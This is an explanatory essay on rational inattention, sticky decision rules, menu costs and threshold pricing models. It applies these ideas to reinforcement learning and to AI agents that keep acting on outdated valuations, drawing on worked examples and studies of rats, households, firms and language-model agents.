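# Rational inattention and sticky decision rules as a model of outdated valuations in AI agents

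## What is the difference between a stored valuation and a fresh one?

Economists use two ideas, rational inattention and sticky decision rules, to explain why people and firms keep acting as they did after conditions change. Rational inattention is the theory that agents choose what to notice by weighing how much information would improve their decisions against the effort of processing it. A sticky decision rule is a way of acting that an agent keeps because revising it takes money, effort or thought. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a rat or a computer program.

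Economists took up the subject because the simplest model of rational choice does a poor job of explaining some ordinary behavior. Shops keep the same price for months while their costs change, and households stay with a mortgage or savings plan after a better one has appeared. Slow price changes also matter in macroeconomics because they are one reason a fall in spending can put people out of work instead of only lowering prices.

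AI agents raise a similar question. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling other software. It learns ways of acting from its training and from its work so far. If the world then changes, the agent may keep valuing a means that no longer serves its end. Whether the economists' models describe such a case depends on what has gone out of date.

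### Goals, beliefs and values

Economists write an agent's goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, including the probability of each outcome if it takes a given action. A decision rule, or policy, maps each situation the agent faces to the action it takes.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to give their sister penicillin for pneumonia. The utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and the decider believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. Weighting each outcome's utility by its probability gives an expected utility of 0.9 for the drug and 0.3 for doing nothing, so the decider gives the drug. The expected utility of each action is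 thus calculated from the utilities of its possible outcomes. If the decider became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, the ranking of the actions would flip, even though the wish to save the sister had not changed.

Penicillin has instrumental value in this example because it is worth something only for what it leads to. The sister's life has terminal value, which means that the decider wants it for its own sake. Philosophers often call this intrinsic value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two ways of naming the same thing. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this confuses the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness with the contrast between ends and means. Only the second contrast matters for outdated valuations, because it concerns how an agent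 values a thing, whatever worth the thing may have in itself.

A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action or situation is, which the agent reuses without working it out again. Instrumental value depends on beliefs, so an ideal reasoner would never need to store it and could work out the worth of every means afresh from its goal and current beliefs. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a computational shortcut that is useful as long as a means leads to its end with some regularity, and adds that "you sometimes have to toss away the cached value".

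### Looking a value up and working it out

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions, has precise versions of both procedures. After each action the program receives a reward, a number measuring how good the immediate result was. The program tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually counting later rewards for somewhat less. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the program can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on.

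*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) distinguishes model-free from model-based methods by what they do at the moment of decision. A model-free method does little computing then, because it relies on cached values learned from experienced rewards. A model-based method uses a model of how the world works to simulate what each action would lead to. This requires more computing per decision but often less experience, since learning how a world works can be easier than learning the right response to every situation in it.

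The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a table with one stored value for each action in each situation. Having acted, it adds the reward it has just received to the best stored value available in the new situation, discounted because it lies in the future. It compares this sum with the old stored value of the action and moves the old value a fraction of the way towards it:

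new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the program's new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ and the learning rate α both lie between 0 and 1, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the program got minus what it expected.

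The basic method updates only the value of the action just taken. Every other entry in the table stays the same, however much the world has changed. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the stored values converge on the correct ones if the program keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely, the world's rules don't change, and the values are kept in a literal look-up table.

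### A closed depot

A delivery agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has learned that visiting a certain depot is worth 10. The depot then closes, so each visit earns no reward and leads to none later. On the first visit after the closure, the prediction error is 0 − 10 = −10, and the stored value drops by a tenth of that, to 9. The second visit lowers it to 8.1. After n visits it is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 1 on the 22nd visit, when it reaches 0.98. If the agent stops visiting, the stored value stops changing.

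The number of those visits the agent makes depends on its alternatives. Suppose another job has a stored value of 4 and the agent always picks the job with the highest stored value. After nine wasted trips, the depot's stored value has fallen to 3.87 and the agent switches. The 3.87 then stays in the table unless the agent returns. It does no harm while the other job pays 4, but if that job gets worse and its stored value falls below 3.87, the agent will drive back to a depot that closed long ago.

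Programs of this kind usually explore, meaning they occasionally take an action that does not look best, and this slowly reduces the error in their stored values. Under softmax, a common choice rule, the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the gap between their values. At a temperature of 1, an agent that values the depot at 1 and the other job at 4 still tries the depot about once in 21 choices.

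A planner, by contrast, changes one entry in its model when it learns that the depot has closed, and every plan that goes through the depot loses its value before the agent makes a wasted trip. But if the planner doesn't learn of the closure, it will compute a fresh valuation from an outdated belief and still go to the depot.

Stored valuations have a further weakness when an action is several steps from its goal. Suppose turning towards the depot at a junction has a stored value of 9. Someone then places the agent directly at the depot, over and over, until the value stored there is close to 0. The stored value of the turn is still 9, because the agent has not made it since, and making it once more lowers that value only to about 8.1. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes laboratory tests that work this way, in which the experimenter changes what lies at the end of a route without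 letting the subject start from the beginning. A pure model-free learner still prefers the starting point that used to be better.

The conditions that ensure good learning in a stable world can slow learning in a changing one. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires learning rates that shrink with experience, so that chance variation in rewards averages out. One simple schedule of this kind makes each stored value the average of all rewards so far. Under this schedule, the longer the depot has provided rewards, the longer the agent takes to give it up once they stop. After 100 visits worth 10 each, the agent would need more than 900 empty visits to bring the average below 1.

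Real systems seldom store each value separately in a table. Neural networks apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones, and even simple models can do some of this. In Barberis and Jin's *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior* (2026), for example, an investor's experience with one allocation to stocks also changes the value of nearby allocations. Generalizing in this way would help the depot agent if it had been visiting similar depots that had closed too, but it could also mislead the agent about those still open.

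### Why an agent would keep stored values

Animals seem to cache valuations, and there is a decent argument that they should, even though the depot example makes caching look foolish. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) starts from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less appealing, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and bring back the lever without any food so that the rats can't learn anything new during the test. Moderately trained rats press much less, but rats trained for a long time on one lever and one food keep pressing.

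Daw and colleagues explain the switch by accuracy. Planning makes good use of scarce experience, but each further step of looking ahead adds error. A cache needs a lot of experience before its values are accurate, but then it returns them with almost no computation. If the brain relies on whichever system is more certain of its estimate, habit should take over after long practice at simple tasks, particularly for actions some way from the reward. The data fit that pattern. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the change in a food's value even after long training. Going to the food tray, which comes right before eating, also stayed sensitive, though the evidence for this is thinner. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of results and did not fit the rats' behaviour number by number.

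Yudkowsky remarks that people usually do not drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate there is gone. That is probably right if they made the plan five minutes ago, but evidence from rats suggests it is a less safe assumption on their five-hundredth trip.

### Beliefs, rules and goals

When an agent's van arrives at a closed depot, an observer can't tell from the trip alone why it came. The agent may have an outdated belief that the depot is open, which news of the closure would correct. Or its decision rule may be outdated. In that case, the agent could correctly report that the depot has closed, and its goals haven't changed, but it still acts from a stored value or routine that this knowledge doesn't update. To change the rule, the agent has to re-optimize, which means working out the best action anew from its current beliefs and goals, or make enough wasted trips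 for the rule to adjust.

The remaining possibility is that the agent's goal has changed and it now values depot visits for their own sake. Neither telling it about the closure nor having it plan afresh will stop the visits, because it will still plan how to get to the depot. Its valuation fits its current goal and is outdated only when judged by the visits' original purpose.

Textbook economic models allow for outdated beliefs, and some other models also allow for outdated decision rules. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, point out that standard models give agents the best decision rule for their problem, though trained economists often cannot compute it themselves. In their own model, the agent is unsure how good its actions are and learns from both results and deliberation. Deliberation takes effort, so the agent reasons only as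 far as seems worthwhile. Its decision rule can therefore become outdated, but its utility function cannot, because Ilut and Valchev take it as given, like nearly everyone who works on inattention and sticky rules. An economist who met the agent that loves depots would probably add a taste for depots to its utility function without asking where the taste came from. A model with a fixed utility function cannot address whether learning can turn a means into an end.

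### The same question for trained AI agents

Developers train a language model and then deploy it in a world where tools break, prices move and instructions change. The model may then resemble a shop that still uses last year's prices, but this is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. One is that developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and need no table of action values to act from. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these methods still require value for learning, so valuation still plays a role. But there is no reason to expect such a model to contain a number for the depot that slowly falls from 10.

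The behavioural evidence is mixed. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, people match cards by a rule that they must guess from feedback and that changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that language models typically responded more strongly than people to both positive and negative feedback on this task, which suggests faster adaptation. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses made-up words, each with a correct answer of left or right that flips without warning, and finds that people and models adjust in similar ways. Neither result looks like a model acting on an outdated valuation.

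Agents seem to do worse on longer tasks with real routines. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling work, then changed which group was reliable without telling them. In some runs the newly reliable group had never worked before, and in matched control runs nothing changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 80% of its turns in the control and 39% after the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 94% to 66%, and in many runs it settled on one group early and kept to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell only from 98% to 87%, mostly because it kept calling several groups at once. Newer models have come out since, so these figures may not describe current ones.

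Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The instruction gave no new information about which tools worked. After a change to an unfamiliar group, DeepSeek V4 Pro had missed the reliable group on 36% of turns, and with the instruction it missed on none. This suggests that its decision rule was outdated, since it could already see the failures and lacked only a policy for acting on them. The same instruction did not help Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose misses rose from 34% to 44%.

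## Why can an outdated rule cost so little that nobody corrects it?

The tools in Ye's test either worked or failed, so a bad choice was obvious at once. Many other choices are matters of degree, such as how much to charge for a product or how much of a pay cheque to save. In these cases, an agent can keep using an outdated rule and lose so little that correcting it is hardly worth the effort.

### Why small errors are cheap

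Suppose a shop plots its profit against its price. It earns little if the price barely covers the cost of the goods or is high enough to drive customers away, so profit peaks somewhere in between. The curve is flat at the peak, because if it still sloped upwards there, a slightly higher price would earn more. A small step away from the best price therefore costs almost nothing, and the loss builds up only as the curve bends down.

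Let g be the error in the price as a fraction of the best price, so that g is 0.01 when the price is 1% too high. For small errors,

loss ≈ B × g²

The loss coefficient B measures how sharply the profit curve bends at its peak, and equals half the second derivative of profit with the sign reversed. The slope is zero at the peak, so the loss has no term proportional to g. Economists call this a second-order loss. Halving the error divides a second-order loss by four, but only halves a first-order loss, which is proportional to the error.

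Now give the shop a constant cost per item and a price elasticity of demand of 6, which means that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 6%. Its best price is then 6/5 of its cost. If it charges (1 + g) times that price, its margin on each item is (1 + 6g) times the best margin and its sales are (1 + g)⁻⁶ times the best sales, so

share of maximum profit earned = (1 + 6g) / (1 + g)⁶

For small g this is close to 1 − 15g², so B, as a share of profit, is 15. For any elasticity ε above 1, B is ε(ε − 1)/2. A 1% error would cost a shop that could make $100,000 a year about $150, or 0.15% of its profit, and its manager could easily spend more than that finding the right price.

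The approximation gets worse as the error grows:

| Error in price | Loss by the formula | Exact loss, price too high | Exact loss, price too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 15% | 9.7% | 25% |
| 15% | 34% | 18% | 73% |

Charging too little loses the shop more than charging too much because its margin is only a sixth of its best price. A price 10% too low wipes out 60% of the margin, and an 88% increase in sales doesn't make up for it. At a sixth below the best price, the shop sells at cost and earns nothing, but the formula gives a loss of only 42%.

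### A small loss to the shop and a large one to others

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on this arithmetic in 1985. In their model, some firms leave their wages and prices unchanged after the money supply changes, while the rest choose the best ones they can. The firms that don't adjust suffer only a second-order loss, but output and employment change by a first-order amount. Akerlof and Yellen called these firms' behaviour near-rational because it loses them little compared with the best choice.

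Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, got a similar result from firms that make no mistakes. In his model, a firm pays a menu cost, a small fixed cost such as printing a new catalogue, each time it changes a price. It sets its price in advance, and then demand turns out lower than it expected. If cutting the price would raise profit by less than the menu cost, the firm rationally leaves the price too high.

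If the shop with an elasticity of 6 charges 1% too much, it loses 0.14% of its profit. Its customers lose the equivalent of 5.8% of that profit, about 40 times as much, because some pay more and others stop buying. Those who stop buying valued the item at more than it cost to supply, since even the shop's most profitable price is above cost, so the loss to society is first-order. Mankiw found that when demand falls by 1%, society's loss is 23 times the firm's with an elasticity of 10 and over 200 times with an elasticity of 2.

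These ratios are a little misleading about size. As the fall in demand approaches zero, the ratio tends to infinity but both losses shrink, so a huge ratio can accompany a trivial recession. The effect also depends on whether demand falls or rises. After an unexpected rise, the firm's unchanged price is below the level that would maximize its profit, and in Mankiw's model society then loses no more than the menu cost and may even gain.

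### When others stand still too

Mankiw looked at one firm at a time, while Ball and Romer (1987), in *Real Rigidities and the Non-Neutrality of Money*, asked how much a firm loses by keeping an old price when all the other firms keep theirs. Suppose total spending in the economy falls by 5%. If every other firm cuts its price by 5%, a firm that keeps its old price is 5% too expensive and, with an elasticity of 6, loses about 3% of its profit. If no firm cuts its price, the firm's error is the amount by which weaker demand makes it want to undercut its rivals. If that amount is r% for each 1% fall in demand, the loss is roughly B × (r × fall in demand)². With r at 0.2, the firm's price is 1% too high and it loses about 0.14% of its profit, roughly a twentieth of what it would lose if its rivals had cut their prices. With r at 2, its price is 10% too high and it loses nearly 10%, which is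 more than if its rivals had cut theirs.

Ball and Romer found that in a simple economy with menu costs, r is too large at plausible parameter values for prices to be very sticky. Small menu costs have large effects there only if, for example, people will change their hours of work a lot for a small change in pay. Otherwise a slump lowers the cost of labour sharply, which gives firms a good reason to cut prices. Ball and Romer got larger effects by adding reasons for a firm to keep its prices close to its rivals', such as customers who leave after a price rise but don't notice a price cut. Menu costs alone therefore explain less than Mankiw's ratios imply.

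Expecting others to adjust slowly can make people adjust slowly too. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) describes an experiment in which four players repeatedly set prices and each does best by moving with the others (strategic complementarity). Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 18 to 6 without changing what anyone could earn in real terms. When the payoff tables showed money amounts instead of real ones, prices took a long time to come down, and players lost roughly half their income in the meantime. When each person played against three computers that responded optimally, prices adjusted quickly with either kind of table. Few players, then, were confused themselves, but many expected others to be, so it made sense for them to keep their own prices high.

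In another version, players did best by moving their prices in the opposite direction to the others, a situation called strategic substitutability. About 70% of them jumped to the new equilibrium price immediately. Fehr and Tyran argue that a player who misjudges the others ends up far from the best reply under substitutability but close to it under complementarity, so the mistake is worth avoiding only under substitutability. They also suspect that complementarity can stop people learning, because rational and irrational players then behave almost alike.

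### Household spending

In standard theory, consumers smooth their spending over time and adjust it when they get news about future income. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated what consumers lose if they instead spend each quarter's income as it comes in. The loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter. Cochrane therefore proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial costs as the theory's "economic standard errors", since a test that rejects the theory may have detected only consumers who skipped adjustments that would have gained them almost nothing.

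Cochrane's figure applies to the environments assumed in tests on aggregate data. A household's income usually swings much more than a country's average income. The loss grows with the square of the swings, so swings ten times as large would produce a loss about a hundred times as large.

*Quick-Fixing* (Andre, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by asking 4,981 US households how they would respond to 14 hypothetical gains and losses of between $50 and $10,000. For the $50 amounts, 68% put the whole change into either spending or savings. As the amounts grew, many of these households abruptly switched to splitting the change. Near-rationality predicts this switch, because a crude rule costs little when the sum is small. In a simple example from the paper, a household that spends all of a 5% rise in income, instead of spreading it over two periods, loses the equivalent of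 0.03% of its lifetime consumption. In the paper's full model, these crude rules cost the average household $16 a quarter.

Real payments show a similar pattern. The Alaska Permanent Fund pays residents a large, regular and predictable sum, so under standard theory its arrival should not affect their spending. Küng (2020), in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, found that households spent on average 25% of the payment on services and nondurable goods within a quarter, and that well-off households with plenty of cash spent more than half. Because the payment doesn't rise with income, it is a small part of a rich household's budget, so the household loses little by spending it too soon.

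Near-rationality explains why a poor rule persists much better than it predicts which poor rule will. Only 14% of Andre and colleagues' respondents left their spending unchanged after both a $50 gain and a $50 loss. The others who followed crude rules did change their spending, but not optimally. Usually only one plan is optimal and a vast number come close, so almost any small mistake can be called near-rational after the fact.

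### Where the argument fails

The argument applies only when the payoff has a smooth peak, and some choices don't have one. If a firm sends all its parcels with the cheaper of two carriers, and that carrier becomes 5% more expensive than the other, the firm overpays by 5% on every parcel. Once the other carrier is cheaper, the loss is proportional to the price gap, even when the gap is small.

The closed depot fails the test for a different reason. The best number of visits is now zero, and since the agent cannot make fewer, its best choice lies at the edge of the range, where the payoff curve still slopes. Economists call this a corner solution. With every wasted trip, including the first, the agent loses the full 4 it would have earned at the other job.

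Errors can also accumulate. If rising costs leave the shop's price one percentage point further below the best price each month, the loss is 0.16% of profit in the first month, 4.8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. The losses from a constant error also add up, because the shop pays the menu cost once but bears the loss every month. If the menu cost is 1% of a month's profit, correcting a 1% error pays for itself in the seventh month. Mankiw's model has no time dimension, and he noted that firms would probably react differently to temporary and permanent changes. *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (Nath and Stretcher, 2005) extended the model to many periods and found that it may take relatively large menu costs to stop firms from changing prices after a shock they think is permanent.

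A loss that is a small share of revenue can still be a lot of money. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, found that most large US food chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores. By their estimates, a typical chain should charge about 17% more where customers are least sensitive to price than where they are most sensitive, but the actual difference is 0.4%. The median chain could gain $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue, by setting the best price in each store. That would pay for many pricing analysts, so the cost of working out better prices is a poor explanation for uniform pricing. Industry insiders often mentioned managerial inertia and worries about the brand's image as reasons, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more. If they are right, large losses can persist too, which can't be explained by the argument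 that small errors cause only second-order losses.

The most serious failure for outdated valuations occurs when the agent's measure of its loss is also out of date. Suppose a shop's customers used to have a price elasticity of 2, so its best price was twice its cost. Then online competitors arrive and the elasticity rises to 6. The best price is now 1.2 times cost, and a shop that still charges twice its cost earns only 23% of the profit it could. But if the shop still uses its old estimate of demand, it will calculate that its price is right and its loss is zero. An agent's estimated loss can therefore be small when its real loss is large, and to find the real loss it would have to do much of the rethinking that it is trying to avoid.

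### Weak feedback

The shop could instead try to learn from its results, but this is hardest when the error is small. Suppose its weekly profit varies at random with a standard deviation of 10%, and it compares the best price with one that is 1% off. It would have to try each price for about 36,000 weeks, or nearly 700 years, for the difference in average profit to reach twice its standard error. If its price were 10% too high, nine weeks at each price would be enough. For small errors, halving the error multiplies the time by about 16, because the loss falls to a quarter and the number of weeks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss.

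A bigger drop in profit may not help the shop learn whether its price is wrong. In a recession, profit may fall by a fifth, but most of that fall would have happened at any price. The shop could get clearer differences in profit by testing prices far from the current one, but it would lose more profit during the test.

The same difficulty affects the policy-gradient training of language models, because it relies on differences in reward. If an outdated way of doing a task earns almost as much reward as the best one, the average push towards the better way is close to zero, and random variation can outweigh it. Training doesn't push against losses that the reward leaves out. A pricing program that learned only from the shop's profit would get weak feedback about the 0.14% that the shop loses by charging 1% too much, and none about the 5.8% that its customers lose.

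## How far must conditions move before it pays to change a rule?

A shop whose price is 1% too high loses so little that it can wait before paying to fix the error, but a shop whose price is 10% too low loses a quarter of its profit. The error at which it becomes worth changing the price lies somewhere between those sizes, and depends on the cost of a change, the cost of an error, and how much conditions vary.

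### The inaction band

Economists call the best policy for this kind of problem an Ss rule, a name they took from inventory management. A warehouse that pays a fixed charge for every delivery does best to order nothing until its stock falls to some low level s, and then to order enough to reach a higher level S. A shop that pays a menu cost does something similar with its price. As its costs move, a gap opens between the price it charges and the price it should charge. The shop leaves its price alone while the gap stays within a range called the inaction band. When the gap reaches the edge of the band, the shop pays the menu cost and closes the whole gap, because closing only part of it would cost just as much and the shop would soon have to pay again.

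The shop would have little reason to wait if it knew the gap would last, because even a small loss eventually adds up to more than the menu cost. But costs that have risen may fall back, closing the gap without a price change. They may also rise further, in which case a shop that has waited can change its price once instead of twice.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the best price follows a random walk, so its next move is equally likely to be up or down, whatever it has done before. Its change over a year has a standard deviation of σ. A gap of g between the shop's price and the best price loses the shop B × g² a year, where B is the loss coefficient, and each price change costs ψ. Avinash Dixit published the solution in 1991, and Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello reach it by another route in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (2010). If the shop doesn't discount the future,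 a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it.

The shop changes its price when the gap reaches a threshold X in either direction. The gap follows a random walk, so its square grows by an average of σ² a year, and the gap takes an average of X²/σ² years to go from zero to the threshold. On average, the shop therefore changes its price σ²/X² times a year and spends ψσ²/X² a year on menu costs.

The gap starts from zero after every change and disappears whenever it reaches the edge, so it spends most of its time near the middle of the band. A graph of how often each gap occurs is a triangle with its peak at zero and its corners at −X and X. The average of g² over that triangle is X²/6, which makes the average loss from pricing errors BX²/6. Adding the two parts gives

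average yearly cost = BX²/6 + ψσ²/X²

A wider band raises the loss from errors and lowers the spending on menu costs. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to X, BX/3 − 2ψσ²/X³, equals zero, so

X⁴ = 6ψσ²/B

At this threshold the shop loses exactly as much to errors as it spends on changes. The table uses a B of 15, the value for a shop with a price elasticity of 6, and measures costs as shares of the shop's maximum possible annual profit.

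| Menu cost ψ | Volatility σ | Threshold X | Average wait between changes | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | ±9.5% | 0.89 years | 4.5% |
| 2% | 20% | ±13.4% | 0.45 years | 8.9% |
| 0.125% | 10% | ±4.7% | 0.22 years | 1.1% |

The menu cost in the last row is one sixteenth of that in the first, but the threshold is half as wide, because X depends on the fourth root of ψ. For a shop that could make $100,000 a year, a menu cost of $125 is enough to make it worth ignoring errors of up to almost 5%.

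When volatility doubles, the shop tolerates larger errors and still revises its price twice as often. If it kept its old threshold of 9.5% with volatility at 20%, it would have to change its price about every eleven weeks, and menu costs alone would take 8.9% of its profit. It does better to raise the threshold to 13.4%. Judged only by the size of its errors, the shop would seem to have become sluggish, even though it changes its price more often.

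The formula treats prices that are too high the same as prices that are too low. A real shop loses more by charging too little than by charging too much, so it should wait longer to change a price that is too high.

A steady trend in costs also changes the answer. If costs rise by 12% a year without any random movement and the menu cost is 2%, the shop should change its price about every ten months. It should set each new price about 5% above the price that is best that day, so that the price is too high for the first half of the period and too low for the second. This starting error is part of the best plan, and Alvarez and colleagues note that it roughly equals the trend multiplied by half the expected wait between changes.

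The derivation is not specific to prices. For a household deciding whether to refinance its mortgage, the fixed cost is the refinancing fee and the drift is the gap between its current interest rate and the market rate. A developer deciding when to retrain an AI model whose task drifts away from its training data has a similar problem, where ψ is the cost of retraining. But the formula applies only if the loss grows with the square of the drift, and for many tasks nobody has measured whether it does.

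### Changes that are hard to undo

A shop that has raised its price can lower it again for the same menu cost. Other decisions involve spending that the agent can't get back, which economists call a sunk cost. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk in percentage terms.

In one of Dixit's numerical examples, a firm spends $1 to produce each unit and $4 to enter the market for each unit of annual output. Leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has an annual volatility of 10%. By simple accounting, the firm should enter when the price passes $1.10, which covers the running cost plus 10 cents of interest on the $4, and leave when the price drops below $1. In Dixit's model, the firm instead doesn't enter until the price reaches $1.47 or leave until it falls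 to $0.77.

Between these two prices, what the firm does depends on its history. Suppose the price starts at $1.20 and the firm is outside the market. The price rises to $1.50, so the firm enters, and it stays when the price falls back to $1.20. If the price had never risen, the firm would still be outside, so a temporary change in price has had a lasting effect. Economists call this hysteresis, a term from the study of magnets, which stay magnetized after the magnetic field is removed.

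The firm stays at a price of 80 cents because it would have to spend another $4 to come back if the price recovered. This differs from the sunk cost fallacy, in which the firm would stay to justify the $4 it has already spent. The firm also hesitates to enter at $1.20 because the price may soon fall and make the investment a mistake. Even a very small sunk cost has a noticeable effect. With an entry cost of 4 cents, the interest is a tenth of a cent a year, but the thresholds are still about $1.07 for entry and $0.94 for exit.

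Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, argued that this explains why firms don't invest as soon as a price covers their full costs and why they can operate at a loss for long periods before closing. Another possible explanation is that managers may be reluctant to admit failure. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of shocks the firm expects. According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which allows for many kinds, the gap between the thresholds tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but greater volatility doesn't always widen it. Well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are more persistent, presumably because a bad price is then less likely to correct itself.

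Persistence alone is weak evidence that anything about an agent is out of date. A firm that keeps selling at 80 cents knows the price, has worked out the best policy and still wants profit. The same is true of a shop that leaves its price 8% away from the best one. An AI agent that goes on using a tool after a better one has appeared may be right to do so if switching means rewriting a lot of working code. One way to check is to have it start the same kind of task from scratch, with neither tool set up. An agent that was only avoiding the work of switching should then choose the better tool, whereas one with an outdated valuation would probably choose the old one again.

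### Reviewing on a schedule

The shop and the firm in these models always know their gap, at no cost. Real managers have to gather cost figures, check what competitors charge and hold meetings. In Ricardo Reis's 2006 model of inattentive firms, the only cost is that of learning about current conditions. Each firm pays it, makes a plan and then ignores all news until its next review. Alvarez and colleagues solve a version in which the price stays fixed between reviews, and find that the best policy is to review at regular intervals.

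The length of the interval follows from a similar calculation. After a review the expected squared gap grows by σ² a year, so over an interval of length T it averages σ²T/2. If a review costs φ, the average yearly cost is Bσ²T/2 + φ/T, and the best interval is

T = √(2φ/(Bσ²))

With a review cost of 2% of yearly profit and a volatility of 10%, the shop should review its price every 0.52 years. If volatility doubles, it should review every 0.26 years.

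Economists call this kind of policy time-dependent, because the date determines when the agent acts, and they call a threshold rule state-dependent. When reviews and price changes cost the same, the scheduled shop's total cost is √3 times that of the shop that can see its gap for free, or 7.7% of profit instead of 4.5%. The scheduled shop sometimes pays for a review when its price is nearly right, and at other times leaves a large error alone because the next review isn't due. If its costs jump just after a review and leave its price 15% too low, it will lose 73% of its profit for half a year, while a shop with a threshold rule would change its price that day.

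Alvarez and colleagues combined the two costs. Their firm pays φ to learn its gap and a further ψ if it then changes the price. It resets the price only if the gap is outside a band. The size of the gap also affects when the firm looks again. If it leaves a gap g uncorrected, it waits roughly (g/σ)² less than it would after a reset, because a gap near the edge of the band is more likely to cross it soon.

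Suppose a review costs 1% of yearly profit, a change costs 2% and volatility is again 10%. The shop should then review its price about half a year after resetting it, or after about four months if it found a gap of 4% and left it. It should change the price when the gap exceeds about 5%, compared with 9.5% when it could see the gap for free. At each review, the shop has to weigh the menu cost against the profit it would lose before the next one. A 5% gap lasting half a year loses it nearly 2% of yearly profit, about the cost of a change. An agent that sees its errors only occasionally should therefore correct smaller errors than one that always sees them.

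In this example the shop changes its price at about every second review. If only reviews were costly, it would change the price at every review, and if reviews were free, it would review constantly. The number of reviews per change therefore depends on how the two costs compare. In surveys from the 2000s that Alvarez and colleagues collected, the median euro area firm reviewed its price 2.7 times a year and changed it once. In Britain the median was four reviews and two changes, and in Canada it was twelve and four. The surveys often offered only broad choices such as "quarterly" or "yearly", and Alvarez and colleagues think firms actually make between one and two reviews per change. If so, reviewing a price probably costs a firm at least half as much as changing it.

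A 2004 case study by Mark Zbaracki and colleagues supports this. According to *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics* (Costain, Nakov and Rodari, 2021), the study found that most of the cost of adjusting prices came from making decisions and negotiating, and a smaller part came from physically changing the prices. An AI agent can change a setting almost for free, so information and computation may account for an even larger share of its adjustment costs.

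### When the agent misjudges the gap

A threshold rule can fail completely if the agent measures its error with outdated beliefs. A shop that relies on an old estimate of demand sees no gap between its current price and the best one, so it will never change its price, however small the threshold or the cost of a change.

A scheduled review happens even without a signal that something is wrong, so it can catch such an error, but only if the manager re-estimates how customers respond to price. A manager who puts new cost figures into an old demand estimate will confirm the wrong price at every review.

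Both kinds of rule also depend on an estimate of volatility, which can be out of date too. Suppose volatility has risen from 10% to 20% but the shop hasn't noticed. If it keeps the old 9.5% threshold, it changes its price twice as often as it should, and if it keeps reviewing every 0.52 years, it reviews half as often as it should. Either way, its total costs are 25% above the minimum. The threshold rule is still safer in one respect, because the shop responds to the higher volatility, though more often than it should, and its pricing errors stay small, while a shop on a schedule keeps reviewing at the old pace.

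Ye instructed AI agents to switch to another group of tools after a failure, which is a threshold rule with an obvious signal. If an update made a tool's answers slightly worse without causing any failures, the rule would never take effect. An agent would be more likely to notice the change if it compared the tool with an alternative at regular intervals, but the comparisons would use time and computation even when nothing had changed. This is the same trade-off the scheduled shop faces.

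### What prices did in the inflation surge

Time-dependent and state-dependent models behave much alike when inflation is low and steady, so before 2020 economists had trouble using price data to tell them apart. The inflation after the pandemic was a stronger test. In a time-dependent model, the share of firms changing prices each month stays the same and only the size of the changes grows. In a state-dependent model, a large rise in costs pushes many firms over their thresholds at once, so the share should rise.

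Montag and Villar (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.*, found that the share of prices changing each month rose. They used the price records behind the US Consumer Price Index, excluding temporary sales. In the median product category, the share was about 10% in the year before the pandemic, peaked at just over 20% in early 2022, and averaged about 13% in the first eight months of 2024. The average size of a change, ignoring its direction, stayed at roughly 9% to 11%.

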